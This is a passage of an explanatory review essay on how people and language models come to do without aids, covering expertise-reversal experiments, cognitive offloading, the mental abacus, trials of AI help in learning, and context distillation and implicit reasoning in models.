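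The same team ran several experiments like this, training learners between tests. The table shows the differences between groups in standard deviations, and a positive number means the group with more guidance did better.

| More guidance compared with less | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagram with text or alone: operation and troubleshooting | 1.67 | −0.44 |
| Wiring diagram with text or alone: finding faults | 1.89 | −0.88 |
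| Cutting-speed chart with narration or alone | 1.18 | −0.62 |
| Worked examples or problems: relay-circuit programs | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Worked examples or problems: circuit equations | −0.26 | −0.75 |
| Worked examples or exploration: circuit equations | 0.69 | −0.33 |

(A worked example is a problem with its solution written out step by step.)

### Harm or a benefit that runs out

In the relay-circuit experiment, guidance became less useful but did not become harmful. Kalyuga et al. write in the abstract of the 2001 paper reporting the experiment that problem solving "proved superior" once trainees had more experience. But the table shows problem solving to be superior only in the other experiment that compared examples with problems. Trainees in that experiment knew something about the subject from the start, and examples never had an advantage.

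The benefit of help can shrink as people learn more because help has less to add, and an easy test will hide any remaining difference because everyone scores near the top. Neither explains why a group without help would do better. For that to happen, the help must take something from the learner, such as attention, effort or practice. If the benefit only disappears, a teacher can leave the help in place and waste only a little time, but if the help starts to hinder learners, she has to notice when that happens.

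According to Kalyuga, partial reversals were more common than full ones. In a partial reversal, the effect of guidance differs significantly between beginners and experts, but is not significant within one of the two groups. Partial reversals could be more common because guidance rarely harms experts, or because the studies were too small to detect the harm. Most had 40 or fewer experts in total. With 20 in each condition, a difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant, so a study of that size would miss a true harm of 0.4 standard deviations about three times out of four.

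Combining studies helps with this problem. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, an article for teachers, summarizes a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod. The meta-analysis covered 60 studies with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while learners with a lot of prior knowledge did better with less support, by 0.428. At those sizes, a beginner with high support would outscore one with low support about 64 times in 100, and an advanced learner with low support would outscore one with high support about 62 times in 100. The gain for beginners is smaller than in most of the apprentice experiments, but the loss for advanced learners is about as large as the average loss after training in those experiments.

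### What changes the size of the effect

The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, according to Learning and the Brain. Few of the studies took place in primary schools, so the average effect is a poor guide to how three-year-olds with a block puzzle would respond.

The effect of guidance also depends on how difficult the material is. In a 2006 study by Lee and colleagues, middle-school students learned about gases from a computer simulation. Some saw only words and numbers for temperature, pressure and volume, while others also saw pictures, such as a burner for temperature. When the simulation dealt with two of these quantities at a time, the pictures helped students who knew little science and hindered those who knew more. When it dealt with all three at once, the pictures helped both groups. Students who know enough to do without help on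 an easy problem can therefore still need it on a harder one.

At the other extreme, some people know too little to benefit from help. Seufert (2003) gave students hints for connecting a scientific text with its pictures. The hints helped students with moderate knowledge, but those with the least didn't understand the basic concepts well enough to use them, just as Leont'ev's five-year-olds couldn't make use of the colored cards.

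Whether the reversal appears can also depend on the kind of test. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) describes an experiment in which 93 students learned statistics. The reversal appeared when students had to apply what they had learned to something new, but not when they only had to remember it.

### Boredom and lost practice

Guidance may hinder experts because they lose interest, rather than because they have to reconcile it with what they already know. Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory suggests that a capable learner will resent being led through the basics.

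Nückles and colleagues (2010), as described by Chartered College, found some evidence for this when they asked psychology students to keep journals about what they were learning. Prompts on how to write the entries helped at the start of the semester. In the second half, students with and without prompts learned equally well, but those with prompts were less motivated and made less effort. Students whose prompts faded as they improved did better than students who kept the prompts throughout.

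Guidance can also deprive experts of practice. A learner who reads the next step doesn't have to recall it, and recalling a step helps the learner remember it. Leahy and Sweller (2005) taught primary-school children to read a bus timetable. As beginners, the children learned more by studying the worked procedure. Two weeks later, when they were more experienced, they learned more by imagining themselves carrying it out, which required them to supply the steps.

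Research on reading also fits this explanation. McNamara and colleagues (1996) gave people a science text with or without extra explanations. Readers who knew the subject answered inference questions better after reading the text without the explanations, perhaps because they had to fill the gaps themselves. But they answered questions about what the text said better after reading the version with explanations. This suggests that the explanations didn't overload their working memory, since overload should also have made them remember less of the text.

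The ratings in the cutting-speed experiment support Kalyuga's explanation. Recalling steps is usually harder than listening to them, so if the bare chart had helped the experienced apprentices by giving them extra practice, they should have found it more difficult, but they found it easier. The cause may well depend on the kind of help, with narration taking up attention and worked examples taking away practice.

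An experiment could separate the explanations by testing experts while they have the guidance and again a week later without it. If the problem is reconciling the guidance with what they already know, they should work more slowly or make more mistakes while they have it. If they are missing practice, they should do well at first and worse later. If they are bored, a reward for good work should remove much of the harm.

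### Finding the crossover

The crossover is the level of knowledge at which help makes no difference. To find it, a teacher needs scores from learners at several levels, some taught with help and some without. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a school gives a pretest marked from 0 to 10 and that final scores follow two straight lines, where x is the pretest mark:

score with help = 50 + 2x

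score without help = 38 + 4x

benefit of help = 12 − 2x

| Pretest mark | With help | Without help | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 | 46 | 8 |
| 6 | 62 | 62 | 0 |
| 9 | 68 | 74 | −6 |

The benefit is zero when x is 6, so the school should help learners below 6 and leave those above it to work alone. If the school also counts the tutor's time, it should stop earlier. For example, if that time is worth 3 points on the final score, help is worth giving only while 12 − 2x is more than 3, or below a mark of 4.5. Small errors in the pretest matter little for learners near 6. A learner whose true mark is 5 loses only 2 points if the school stops helping her too soon, while one at 9 loses 6 points if it never stops.

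Teachers cannot use the meta-analysis to find the point at which guidance starts to hinder a learner, because prior knowledge has no common scale across subjects. Learners also reach that point at different times for different parts of a task. Someone may need no help with setting up an equation but a lot with solving it, and Kalyuga's ideal is to give guidance only on the unfamiliar parts.

That requires frequent testing, so Kalyuga and Sweller devised a quick method in which a learner briefly sees a problem and gives only her first step toward the answer. Faced with 3x + 7 = 19, a beginner might write 3x = 19 − 7, while someone with more practice goes straight to x = 4. In several school subjects, these tests took as little as a fifth of the time of ordinary tests, and the correlation between scores on the two was as high as 0.92. They then built an algebra program that used the method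 to decide how much of each solution to show. Students who used it improved by 0.46 standard deviations more than students whose guidance did not depend on their answers.

### Where the expert's knowledge came from

A learner who no longer benefits from help can evidently manage without it. If the help starts to interfere, she probably also has her own way of doing what it did. Kalyuga argues that a schema and a set of instructions can both direct a person's work, and that they interfere with each other because both are active at once. A schema taking over the role of instructions is close to what Vygotsky meant by an outside sign becoming an inner one.

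But the interference doesn't show that the learners' knowledge came from the help. In the cutting-speed experiment, all the apprentices did the same training exercises between tests, including those who had started with the bare chart. They could have learned to read the chart from those exercises, whether or not they had heard the narration. In the statistics experiment, the researchers produced "experts" by giving randomly chosen students an introductory text with more examples and illustrations. These students gained their knowledge before they saw the redundant explanations.

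In most of the other studies, experts and beginners were different people. Yeung and colleagues (1998) found that fifth graders understood a text better when definitions of difficult words appeared directly above them, while university students did better with a glossary at the end. The university students had learned their vocabulary through years of reading and schooling, not from those definitions.

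An expert's internal version of the guidance can also differ from the original. The psychologist Richard Mayer suggested that instructions may conflict with the way an expert already understands a subject. A bookkeeper who has her own method of finding errors may do worse with a checklist because its steps are in a different order.

As with the forbidden-colors game, showing that the knowledge came from the guidance would require a randomly chosen comparison group that trains for just as long without it. The guidance could also include a harmless quirk, such as an unusual order of steps. If only the learners who trained with the guidance later follow that order on their own, they probably learned it from the guidance. The same caution applies if a language model does worse when developers put back a harness it has learned to do without.

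## When people learn to do without an aid and when they keep using it

People often keep using an aid after they could manage without it, sometimes even when it has begun to slow them down, as in the expertise reversal effect. Psychologists call the use of such aids offloading, which Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert defined broadly in 2016 as physical action that changes a task so that it takes less mental work. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) counts tilting one's head to look at a crooked picture as an example, along with diaries and phone alerts. This section focuses on cases in which the aid does work that memory or reasoning could have done.

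*From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection* summarizes Risko and Gilbert's model, in which people choose between an aid and their own memory based on what they believe about each. They use the aid more when it is quick and reliable, when remembering takes effort, and when they expect to forget.

### The price of looking something up

In *Acquisition vs. Memorization Trade-Offs Are Modulated by Walking Distance and Pattern Complexity*, Hardiess, Basten and Mallot (2011) asked people to copy a pattern of colored blocks some distance from their work area. Some people memorized one block per visit, and others memorized a large part of the pattern and built it in one go. The second method became more common when the walk was longer or the pattern simpler. Young children also memorize more when looking takes more effort, according to *Regulating Memory Use*.

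In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) had 172 students copy arrangements of 12 everyday objects on a tablet. The screen showed either the original or the copy, and students could switch between them as often as they liked. For half of the students, the original took two seconds to open. They opened it 2.31 times per arrangement, compared with 3.61 in the other group. In a surprise test later, the delayed group put 7.07 of the 12 objects in the right place, compared with 5.91. Copying took them longer, 55 seconds compared with 49, not counting the delays.

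The delay might have helped simply by giving students time to rehearse. An analysis suggests that most of the benefit came from looking less often, but the experiment randomized only the delay, not how often students looked. In a second experiment, with eight objects, half the students knew that a test was coming. Those students looked less and remembered about one more object than the others, whether or not the model opened slowly. A third experiment made some students look at the model as much as possible. Those who knew about the test could almost completely make up for the harm this caused, so people can still learn while using an aid if they intend to.

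A small obstacle doesn't make people memorize much, though. In *Just-in-Time Encoding Into Visual Working Memory Is Contingent Upon Constant Availability*, Hoogerbrugge, Strauch and colleagues (2024) had 23 people copy six shapes from an example. When the example was always visible, they looked at it 7.66 times, more than once per shape. When it was visible for only about two seconds in every six, they still looked 6.63 times and placed slightly less than one shape per look.

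### Too many reminders

Gilbert designed a game that shows whether people use reminders more than they should. The player drags numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but a circle may briefly appear in a color, which means that it must go to a different side when its turn comes. The player can remember this, or move the circle next to the correct side straight away, like leaving a parcel by the front door. Each circle is worth 10 points from memory and fewer with reminders. On some rounds the computer dictates the method, to measure how accurate the player is with each one. The two methods earn the same when

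points offered with reminders = 10 × accuracy from memory ÷ accuracy with reminders

If a correct answer from memory earns 10 points, a player who gets 60 percent right from memory and 100 percent with reminders should use reminders only when a correct answer with them earns more than 6 points.

Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, found that players were 65 percent accurate from memory and 97 percent accurate with reminders. On average, players should have switched to reminders when these were worth 6.66 points per circle, but they switched at 5.06. When reminders were worth 6 points, a typical player chose them and could expect about 5.8 points per circle, instead of 6.5 from memory.

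Low confidence was part of the reason. Before the game, these players expected to get only 47 percent right from memory. Another group predicted their scores on five practice rounds and then saw how they had done, and their excess use of reminders was half as large. An earlier experiment, *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, corrected people's confidence without changing their use of reminders, but it didn't pay them for choosing well. Paying people for performance reduces the bias toward reminders, and even overconfident players set too many, so Gilbert and colleagues think people also want to avoid effort.

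Habit also affects whether people keep using an aid. In an experiment by Scarampi and Gilbert, people who first had to use reminders or rely on memory tended to keep doing so when they could choose. Some AI agents likewise keep loading skill files after training on the same skills. But forcing people to use an aid can also teach them when they need it. *Children Show More Selective Cognitive Offloading After First Being Compelled to Offload* reports that children who first had to use an aid for everything later became more selective about when they used it.

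Outside the game, setting more reminders than necessary may be sensible. In one of Gilbert's experiments, people forgot about 45 percent of their intentions without reminders and about 5 percent with them. Forgetting a pill can also be far worse than setting an unneeded alarm.

The evidence that reminders weaken later memory is mixed. Scarampi and Gilbert found no effect in the short term. Setionago (2026), in *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills*, describes two experiments by Fellers and Storm in which students had to remember to do things such as press the space bar at any word of three syllables. Once the reminders were gone, students who had used them remembered less often than students who had never had any. The results may differ because Fellers and Storm's students repeated the same task, so those without reminders had already practiced it, while the circles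 game gives new instructions every round.

### An abacus in the head

The abacus is a clear case of an aid that people learn to do without, because practiced users can calculate on an imagined one, called a mental abacus. On a Japanese abacus, each column stands for one digit and has an upper bead worth five and four lower beads worth one each. When a user adds 4 to 3, only one lower bead is left to add, so she brings down the upper bead and takes away one lower bead, which makes 7. The same movement works in every column.

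Children practice on a real abacus until the movements are automatic. Then they calculate by picturing the beads, often moving their fingers as if the abacus were there. In all six studies of children that *Cognitive training using the abacus* reviews, the training used a physical abacus at only one stage. *Reducing Individual Variation for fMRI Studies in Children* describes 16 Chinese eight-year-olds who could calculate on an imagined abacus after a year of training.

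Interference experiments support the idea that experts use a mental image of the abacus. *A comparison of mental arithmetic performance in time and frequency domains* describes how Hatano and colleagues asked abacus users to remember digits while doing another task. A task with spoken words disturbed more skilled users less, while a visual task disturbed them more. Frank and Barner concluded from a study of 38 people that users store the image column by column. They also found that repeating words aloud disrupted practiced users' calculations less than those of people without the training. The inner sign in this case keeps the visual form of the outer one, unlike silent speech, which was Vygotsky's favorite inner sign.

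In 1984 James Stigler reported that abacus-trained children in Taiwan tended to make errors of exactly five in a column, as if they had misplaced the upper bead. Someone who learned arithmetic with pencil and paper has little reason to make that mistake, so it is good evidence that the children's skill came from the abacus.

Not every child learns to calculate with an imagined abacus. Barner and colleagues randomly assigned classes in India, with 204 children in total, to three years of either abacus lessons or additional standard mathematics lessons. On average the abacus group became better at arithmetic, but children who began with a weaker memory for visual patterns and positions benefited less. The children mainly learned a way of calculating. The lessons did not improve their memory for patterns and positions, although some studies in the abacus review did find such an improvement.

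### Files, maps and calculators

People rarely learn the contents of a saved file in this way. In 2011 Sparrow, Liu and Wegner had people type trivia into a computer, and those who believed the computer would save it remembered less. In another of their experiments, people took longer to name the ink color of computer-related words after hard questions, which suggested that the questions had made them think of computers. A large replication project repeated the ink-color experiment in 2018 and did not find the effect. It did not test the typing experiment, but Schooler and Storm did in 2021, and found that people remembered saved information less well when they had reason to think that saving was reliable. The popular claim that search engines are changing human memory therefore rests on a narrower finding, that people make less effort to remember what they trust a computer to keep.

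Relying on an aid can be useful. *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* describes a study by Storm and Stone in which saving one list of words made the next list easier to learn, because the first interfered less.

The evidence on satellite navigation is weaker. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 drivers and found that those who had used satellite navigation most were worse at finding their way through a virtual environment without it. When they retested 13 of the drivers three years later, heavier users had declined more. But the retested group was small and the researchers hadn't assigned anyone to use satellite navigation, so the study can't establish that it caused the decline.

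Hembree and Dessart combined 79 studies in 1986 and found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons kept their pencil-and-paper skills, except in fourth grade. These students were still practicing arithmetic by hand, whereas a driver who always follows spoken directions gets little practice at choosing a route.

### AI help and what remains afterwards

A chatbot can do an assignment for a student or explain how to do it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared these kinds of help among nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students practiced mathematics with their usual books and notes, with an ordinary chatbot, or with a version that gave hints written by teachers and withheld the answers. The study had four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math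 learning*. All the students then took an exam without AI.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026) had adults solve fraction problems for about ten minutes, some with a chatbot that already had the answers. They then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with an unfamiliar code library, with or without an AI assistant, and then take a quiz. Contractor and Reyes (*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about a topic such as gene editing and write an essay on it, then tested them immediately afterwards and again a week later.

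The table compares people who had AI with people who did not.

| Trial | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Practice scores 48% higher | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, hints only | Practice scores 127% higher | About the same |
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | More problems solved | 57% solved, against 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | More problems solved | 71% solved, against 77% |
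| Shen and Tamkin | About 23 minutes, against 25 | Quiz score 50%, against 67% |
| Contractor and Reyes | Better essays, by 0.34 standard deviations | Test score 7.2 points higher at once, 3.9 a week later |

In Turkey, withholding the answers removed the harm. But students who had more than doubled their practice scores with this chatbot did no better in the exam than students without AI, so practice scores were a very poor guide to learning. Teachers had also prepared this chatbot's hints, so its better result compared with the other chatbot may be partly due to the quality of the help.

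The large gap in the first fractions experiment is partly an artifact of who was excluded. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass this test by asking it for the answers. As a result, 43 of 163 people without AI were excluded, but only 6 of 191 with it. The second experiment screened people before the chatbot appeared, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. That result is more reliable, but it comes from three problems given minutes later to people whose pay did not depend on their answers.

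The programmers who had the assistant scored 17 points lower than those who didn't, and they saved so little time that the time difference could be chance. Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the study, reports that the largest gap in scores was on questions about finding errors. Among those with the assistant, people who kept asking it to fix their code averaged 24 percent, while those who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86 percent. But these averages come from small groups, since only 26 people had the assistant and they fell into six patterns of use.

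The undergraduates' results were in the opposite direction, as were those of other experiments. Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other experiments, which means that a student with AI would outscore one without it about 55 times in 100. In their own trial, both groups studied for the same length of time, so nobody could use AI to finish early. The AI group spent less of that time writing and more reading. Most used the chatbot for explanations, and only 9 percent used it purely to do the work. The gain a week later was small enough that it could be due to chance.

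In most of these trials, people who asked for explanations or hints did better alone than people who asked for answers (76 versus 65 percent in the second fractions experiment). But people chose how to use the tool, and those who wanted to learn may have been more likely to ask for explanations. Experiments that randomly select which people to steer are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, and in four of them, steering learners away from having the AI do the work raised their later scores.

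Almost all of these tests took place within days. The longest delay was 45 days, in a trial by Barcaui (2025) described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). Students who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 points lower on a surprise test. Even this result shows a failure to learn something new rather than the loss of an old skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) rightly warns that trials of this kind do not establish lasting skill loss.

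### What makes an aid unnecessary

The best-supported explanation is practice at recall. In 2006 Roediger and Karpicke had students either read a passage four times or read it once and recall it three times. Five minutes later, the students who had only reread remembered more of the passage (83 percent, compared with 71 percent). After a week they remembered 40 percent, while those who had practiced recall remembered 61 percent. People who get an answer from an aid don't practice recalling it, which would explain both Fellers and Storm's result and the Turkish exam results. The missing practice also explains why people using an aid can appear to perform best when they are learning least.

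Grinschgl and colleagues' randomized experiments show that making the aid slower to reach also helps, at least for memory over an hour or so. The evidence for AI help is much weaker. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) randomly varied the cost of asking an AI for help with logic puzzles. Later, working alone, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. But people chose whether to ask, and weaker players may ask more often.

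It is less certain that taking an aid away makes people internalize it. Abacus teachers remove the beads, but the trials compare abacus lessons with other kinds of lessons, so they don't show whether removing the beads helps. When Liu and colleagues abruptly removed the chatbot, people did worse. Warning people in advance seems more useful, since students who expected a memory test looked at the aid less and remembered more.

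The argument that regular structure helps people internalize an aid rests mostly on comparing different aids. A child who learns the few bead movements of an abacus can work out any sum, including ones she has never seen. Telephone numbers follow no rule, so someone who learns one still has to look up the next. This difference could plausibly explain why people internalize an abacus and keep using an address book, but researchers have not tested it by giving people regular and irregular versions of the same aid.

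### Is the notebook part of the person?

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that an external aid can be part of a person's mind. Their example is a notebook. Inga and Otto both want to visit a museum on 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. He consults the notebook as readily as Inga consults her memory, trusts its contents, and wrote the address there because he once accepted it as true. They argued that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for Inga, and that he therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened it.

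On this view, Otto has nothing left to internalize, and taking away his notebook is more like injuring him than like testing what he can do alone. Psychologists who study offloading have adopted some of this language, and *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* describes a person and a device as a single memory system. Similarly, if an AI agent keeps its plans in a file, the file would be part of the agent.

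The main objection, from Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that a thing can be closely connected to a thinking process without being part of it, just as the heart depends on oxygen from the air but the air is not part of the heart. Clark replies that the notebook counts because of the role it plays, not just because Otto is connected to it. Critics such as Robert Rupert answer that a notebook and a memory play different roles. Memories compete with one another, and recalling them makes them stronger, as in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, while an address in a notebook stays the same however often Otto reads it.

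A friend can read Otto's notebook, correct the address or tear out the page, but would have to persuade Inga in order to change what she remembers. This difference is a good reason to distinguish between a notebook and memory when studying internalization, even for someone who accepts that both are part of Otto's mind.

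## Training prompts and written reasoning into a model, 2021 to now

A language model relies on a prompt roughly as Otto relies on his notebook, and it has to process the prompt again in every conversation. Context distillation trains the prompt's effect into the weights, so the model no longer has to process the prompt each time.

### Matching the prompted model

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In context distillation, developers run the model with a prompt, as the teacher, and record these probabilities. They then give a copy, the student, the same text without the prompt and adjust the student's weights until its probabilities match the teacher's.

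The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the teacher gives option v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) ln(p(v) ÷ q(v))

where the sum runs over all the options. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. For a prompt c, an input x and a text y, the loss that training reduces is

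loss = average over positions t of KL(p(· | c, x, y before t) ‖ q(· | x, y before t))

Only the teacher's side contains c.

Suppose, for simplicity, that checking an answer is a single choice. With a prompt that tells it to check, a model checks with probability 0.9, and without the prompt it checks with probability 0.2. At the start of training the loss is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.354 − 0.208 ≈ 1.15 nats

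The loss, measured in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), falls as the student checks more often and reaches zero when it checks with probability 0.9, the same as its teacher. If the student checked more often than its teacher, the loss would rise again, to 0.14 nats at a probability of 0.99. Training therefore teaches the student to skip checks as often as the teacher does.

Training a model on the text of a prompt has a different effect from giving it that prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which introduced context distillation at Anthropic, illustrates this with the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model trained on the list gets better at counting but doesn't predict that a new text will start at 64. Similarly, training on the sentence "check your answer" would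 mostly make a model more likely to write that sentence.

### What the first experiments transferred

The Anthropic prompt was 4,600 words long and consisted of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Askell and colleagues ran their largest model with this prompt on ordinary text and on questions and answers from the web, then trained models of several sizes to match its output without the prompt. Among the larger models, this distillation reduced toxic language about as much as the prompt did. But when people compared responses, they preferred the prompted model's to the distilled model's about 53 percent of the time, which the team took as weak evidence that distillation had lost some of the prompt's benefit.

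Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) applied the method to specific tasks in *Learning by Distilling Context*. In one experiment, the teacher saw a task description and four examples, while the student saw only the raw input, with nothing to indicate the task. Training raised the student's score for overlap with reference answers from 9.0 to 34.7, closing about three quarters of the gap to the teacher's score of 43.4.

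They also trained models to answer without writing out their working. A small model first learned to add numbers of up to eight digits by writing out the steps. They then trained it to give only the final answer, and its accuracy without the steps rose from 0 to 95 percent. Two other ways of using the same training data reached only 72 and 61 percent. A much larger model improved only from 1 to 17 percent, perhaps because its training mixed the additions with far more examples of other tasks to stop it from forgetting those tasks. Some of the skill still carried over to simple word problems about adding, where the larger model's accuracy rose from 17 to 30 percent.

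### Absorbing written reasoning

Models often answer hard questions better if they write out their reasoning first. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Yu and colleagues tested whether a model could keep this benefit while answering directly. They ran Llama-2-70B-chat with several methods that use written steps, discarded the steps, and trained the same model on the questions and final answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct or, for the judging task, that agreed with human judges.

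| Task | Written steps | Direct answers before | With written steps | Direct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | Rephrase the question | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Tracking coin flips | Rephrase the question | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| Trivia with a misleading opinion | Rewrite the question without it | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
| Judging which of two answers is better | Score each on several criteria | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 |
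| Grade-school mathematics | Reason step by step | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 |

Three of the trained models did better than the method they learned from. One reason is that Yu and colleagues kept only answers that the model gave consistently, which removed many mistakes. On the last-letter task, they also trained a model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, and it reached 69.5 percent. So more than half of the rise from 30 to 98 percent did not depend on written steps.

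The training may have failed on mathematics because each step needs the result of the one before, and writing gives the model somewhere to keep that result. In the other tasks, the steps mostly helped the model notice what the question was asking or what to ignore. But the amount of training also matters. Yu's team used 7,461 mathematics problems, and only 57 percent of the answers they trained on were right. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained a much smaller model, Mistral 7B, on the answers to about 378,000 mathematics problems, and it solved 38 percent of the test problems without writing any steps.

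Deng's team did better by removing the steps gradually. They began with a model that wrote out all its working, deleted the first few tokens of the working from the training examples, trained again, and continued until only the answer was left. If the working is z₁, …, zₘ and s tokens are already gone, the loss is

−log P(zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ, y | x)

where y is now the answer. With this method Mistral 7B solved 51 percent of the problems, compared with 68 percent when it wrote out its working. GPT-2 Small, a model with only 117 million weights, multiplied two nine-digit numbers correctly 99 percent of the time. Trained on answers alone, it never succeeded.

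The method can fail if tokens are removed too quickly. On seven-digit multiplication, removing 8 tokens in each pass through the data worked, but removing 16 did not. Two runs on nine-digit numbers differed only in their random starting point, and one learned the task while the other failed.

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of computation, but writing out the steps for a nine-digit product takes 246 tokens. The model therefore probably doesn't go through the same steps silently but organizes the calculation differently, much as Vygotsky held that an operation changes when it becomes internal. Deng and colleagues list the loss of readable steps as a limitation of their method. All these models are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a model can now do without writing out its steps.

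### Learning from the student's own text

Early methods trained the student model on text from the teacher or from existing documents. In use, though, the student continues its own text. If it makes an early mistake, it may face a situation its training never included, as *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) explains, and one error can lead to more.

In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *Harness-Zero*, trained the student on text it wrote itself, which is what "on-policy" means. The student answers a question without the prompt. The teacher then reads the prompt, the question and the student's answer, and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Training moves the student toward these probabilities, including at positions that follow its own mistakes.

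They also reversed the KL term, from KL(p ‖ q) to KL(q ‖ p). This raises the starting loss in the checking example from 1.15 to 1.36, and the loss still reaches zero at 0.9. The direction matters when the student cannot match the teacher exactly. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, the teacher checks its work in two ways and each student fails to match it in a different way.

| | Runs a test | Rereads the work | Doesn't check | KL(p ‖ q) | KL(q ‖ p) |
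|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49% | 49% | 2% | | |
| Student A | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Student B | 33% | 33% | 34% | 0.33 | 0.70 |

The original direction heavily penalizes a student for neglecting anything the teacher does often, so it favors Student B over Student A, which almost never rereads. The reverse direction penalizes a student for doing what the teacher rarely does. It favors Student A, which almost always checks, over Student B, which skips the check a third of the time.

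Reversing the KL term also makes rare behavior harder to teach. Training follows the slope of the loss, measured here with respect to the log-odds of checking. For a student that checks with probability 0.2, the slope is 0.70 in the original direction and 0.57 in reverse. For a student that checks with probability 0.001, it is 0.90 in the original direction but 0.009 in reverse, so reverse training barely raises the probability of checking. Developers also save computation by comparing only the student's most probable tokens. Ye, Dong and colleagues compare 256, while *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026), which connects failures to vanishing learning signals, uses 16. A token outside this group has no term in the loss, even if the teacher gives it a high probability.

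Ye and Dong's team tested two kinds of context. For mathematics and two puzzle games, they used notes that a model had written about earlier problems. For medical questions and hate speech detection, they used standing instructions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers or games won.

| Task | No context | With context | Older distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
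| Mathematics | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake (crossing a grid with holes) | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban (pushing a box to a target) | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Medical questions, Llama 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Hate speech, Llama 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

Both kinds of distillation work, but the advantage of the newer one is mostly small. In Sokoban, models trained with the newer method won 69 of 128 games, compared with 66 for the older one. The methods differ in both the source of the text and the direction of the KL term, so this comparison can't show which change helped. *Instruct, Not Answer* uses the student's own text but keeps the original KL direction, so researchers can test the two changes separately.

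The students outperformed the model that still had the context. Ye, Dong and colleagues attribute this to the extra problems the students saw in training. By the internalization gap defined earlier, these students have absorbed everything the context contributed, but some of their gain may have come from practice. Training another student on the same problems, with a teacher that lacked the context, would help separate the effect of practice from the effect of the context.

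On-policy training also did less damage to other abilities than older distillation did. After the team used it to distill a safety prompt into a small model, the model's score on medical questions held steady, about 4 points above the score after older distillation. The teacher had to stay fixed. When the team used the changing student as its own teacher, the Sokoban score reached only 18.8 percent.

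When the team gave an 8-billion-weight model's notes directly to smaller models, the smaller models did worse at mathematics, just as preschoolers remembered fewer words with letters as reminders. But the smaller models improved when they learned to match the larger model while it used the notes. Part of this improvement may simply come from imitating a stronger model.

The approach has since spread to image generators. In *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation*, the teacher received an improved prompt that an agent had written, while the student received only the user's request. The student's average score rose from 60.52 to 65.09. The agent also inspected images and chose among them, but training could capture only what the better prompts contributed, so the student did not learn to do this.

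### Training on written policies

Developers use the same idea to teach conduct. A reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, gives safer answers when the relevant safety policy is in its context. But including a full set of policies makes every context very long. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how Guan and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this with a method they called deliberative alignment. The model first gets a request together with the policy, reasons in writing about which rules apply, and answers. Developers then train on the request, the reasoning and the answer but leave out the policy, so the trained model has to recall the relevant rules and apply them.

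Deliberative alignment keeps the written reasoning, which Yu's and Deng's teams removed, but removes the text that the reasoning refers to. A developer can still see which rule the model cites, but, as with the rewritten trajectories in *EvoIn*, the citation is weak evidence that the rule determined the answer.

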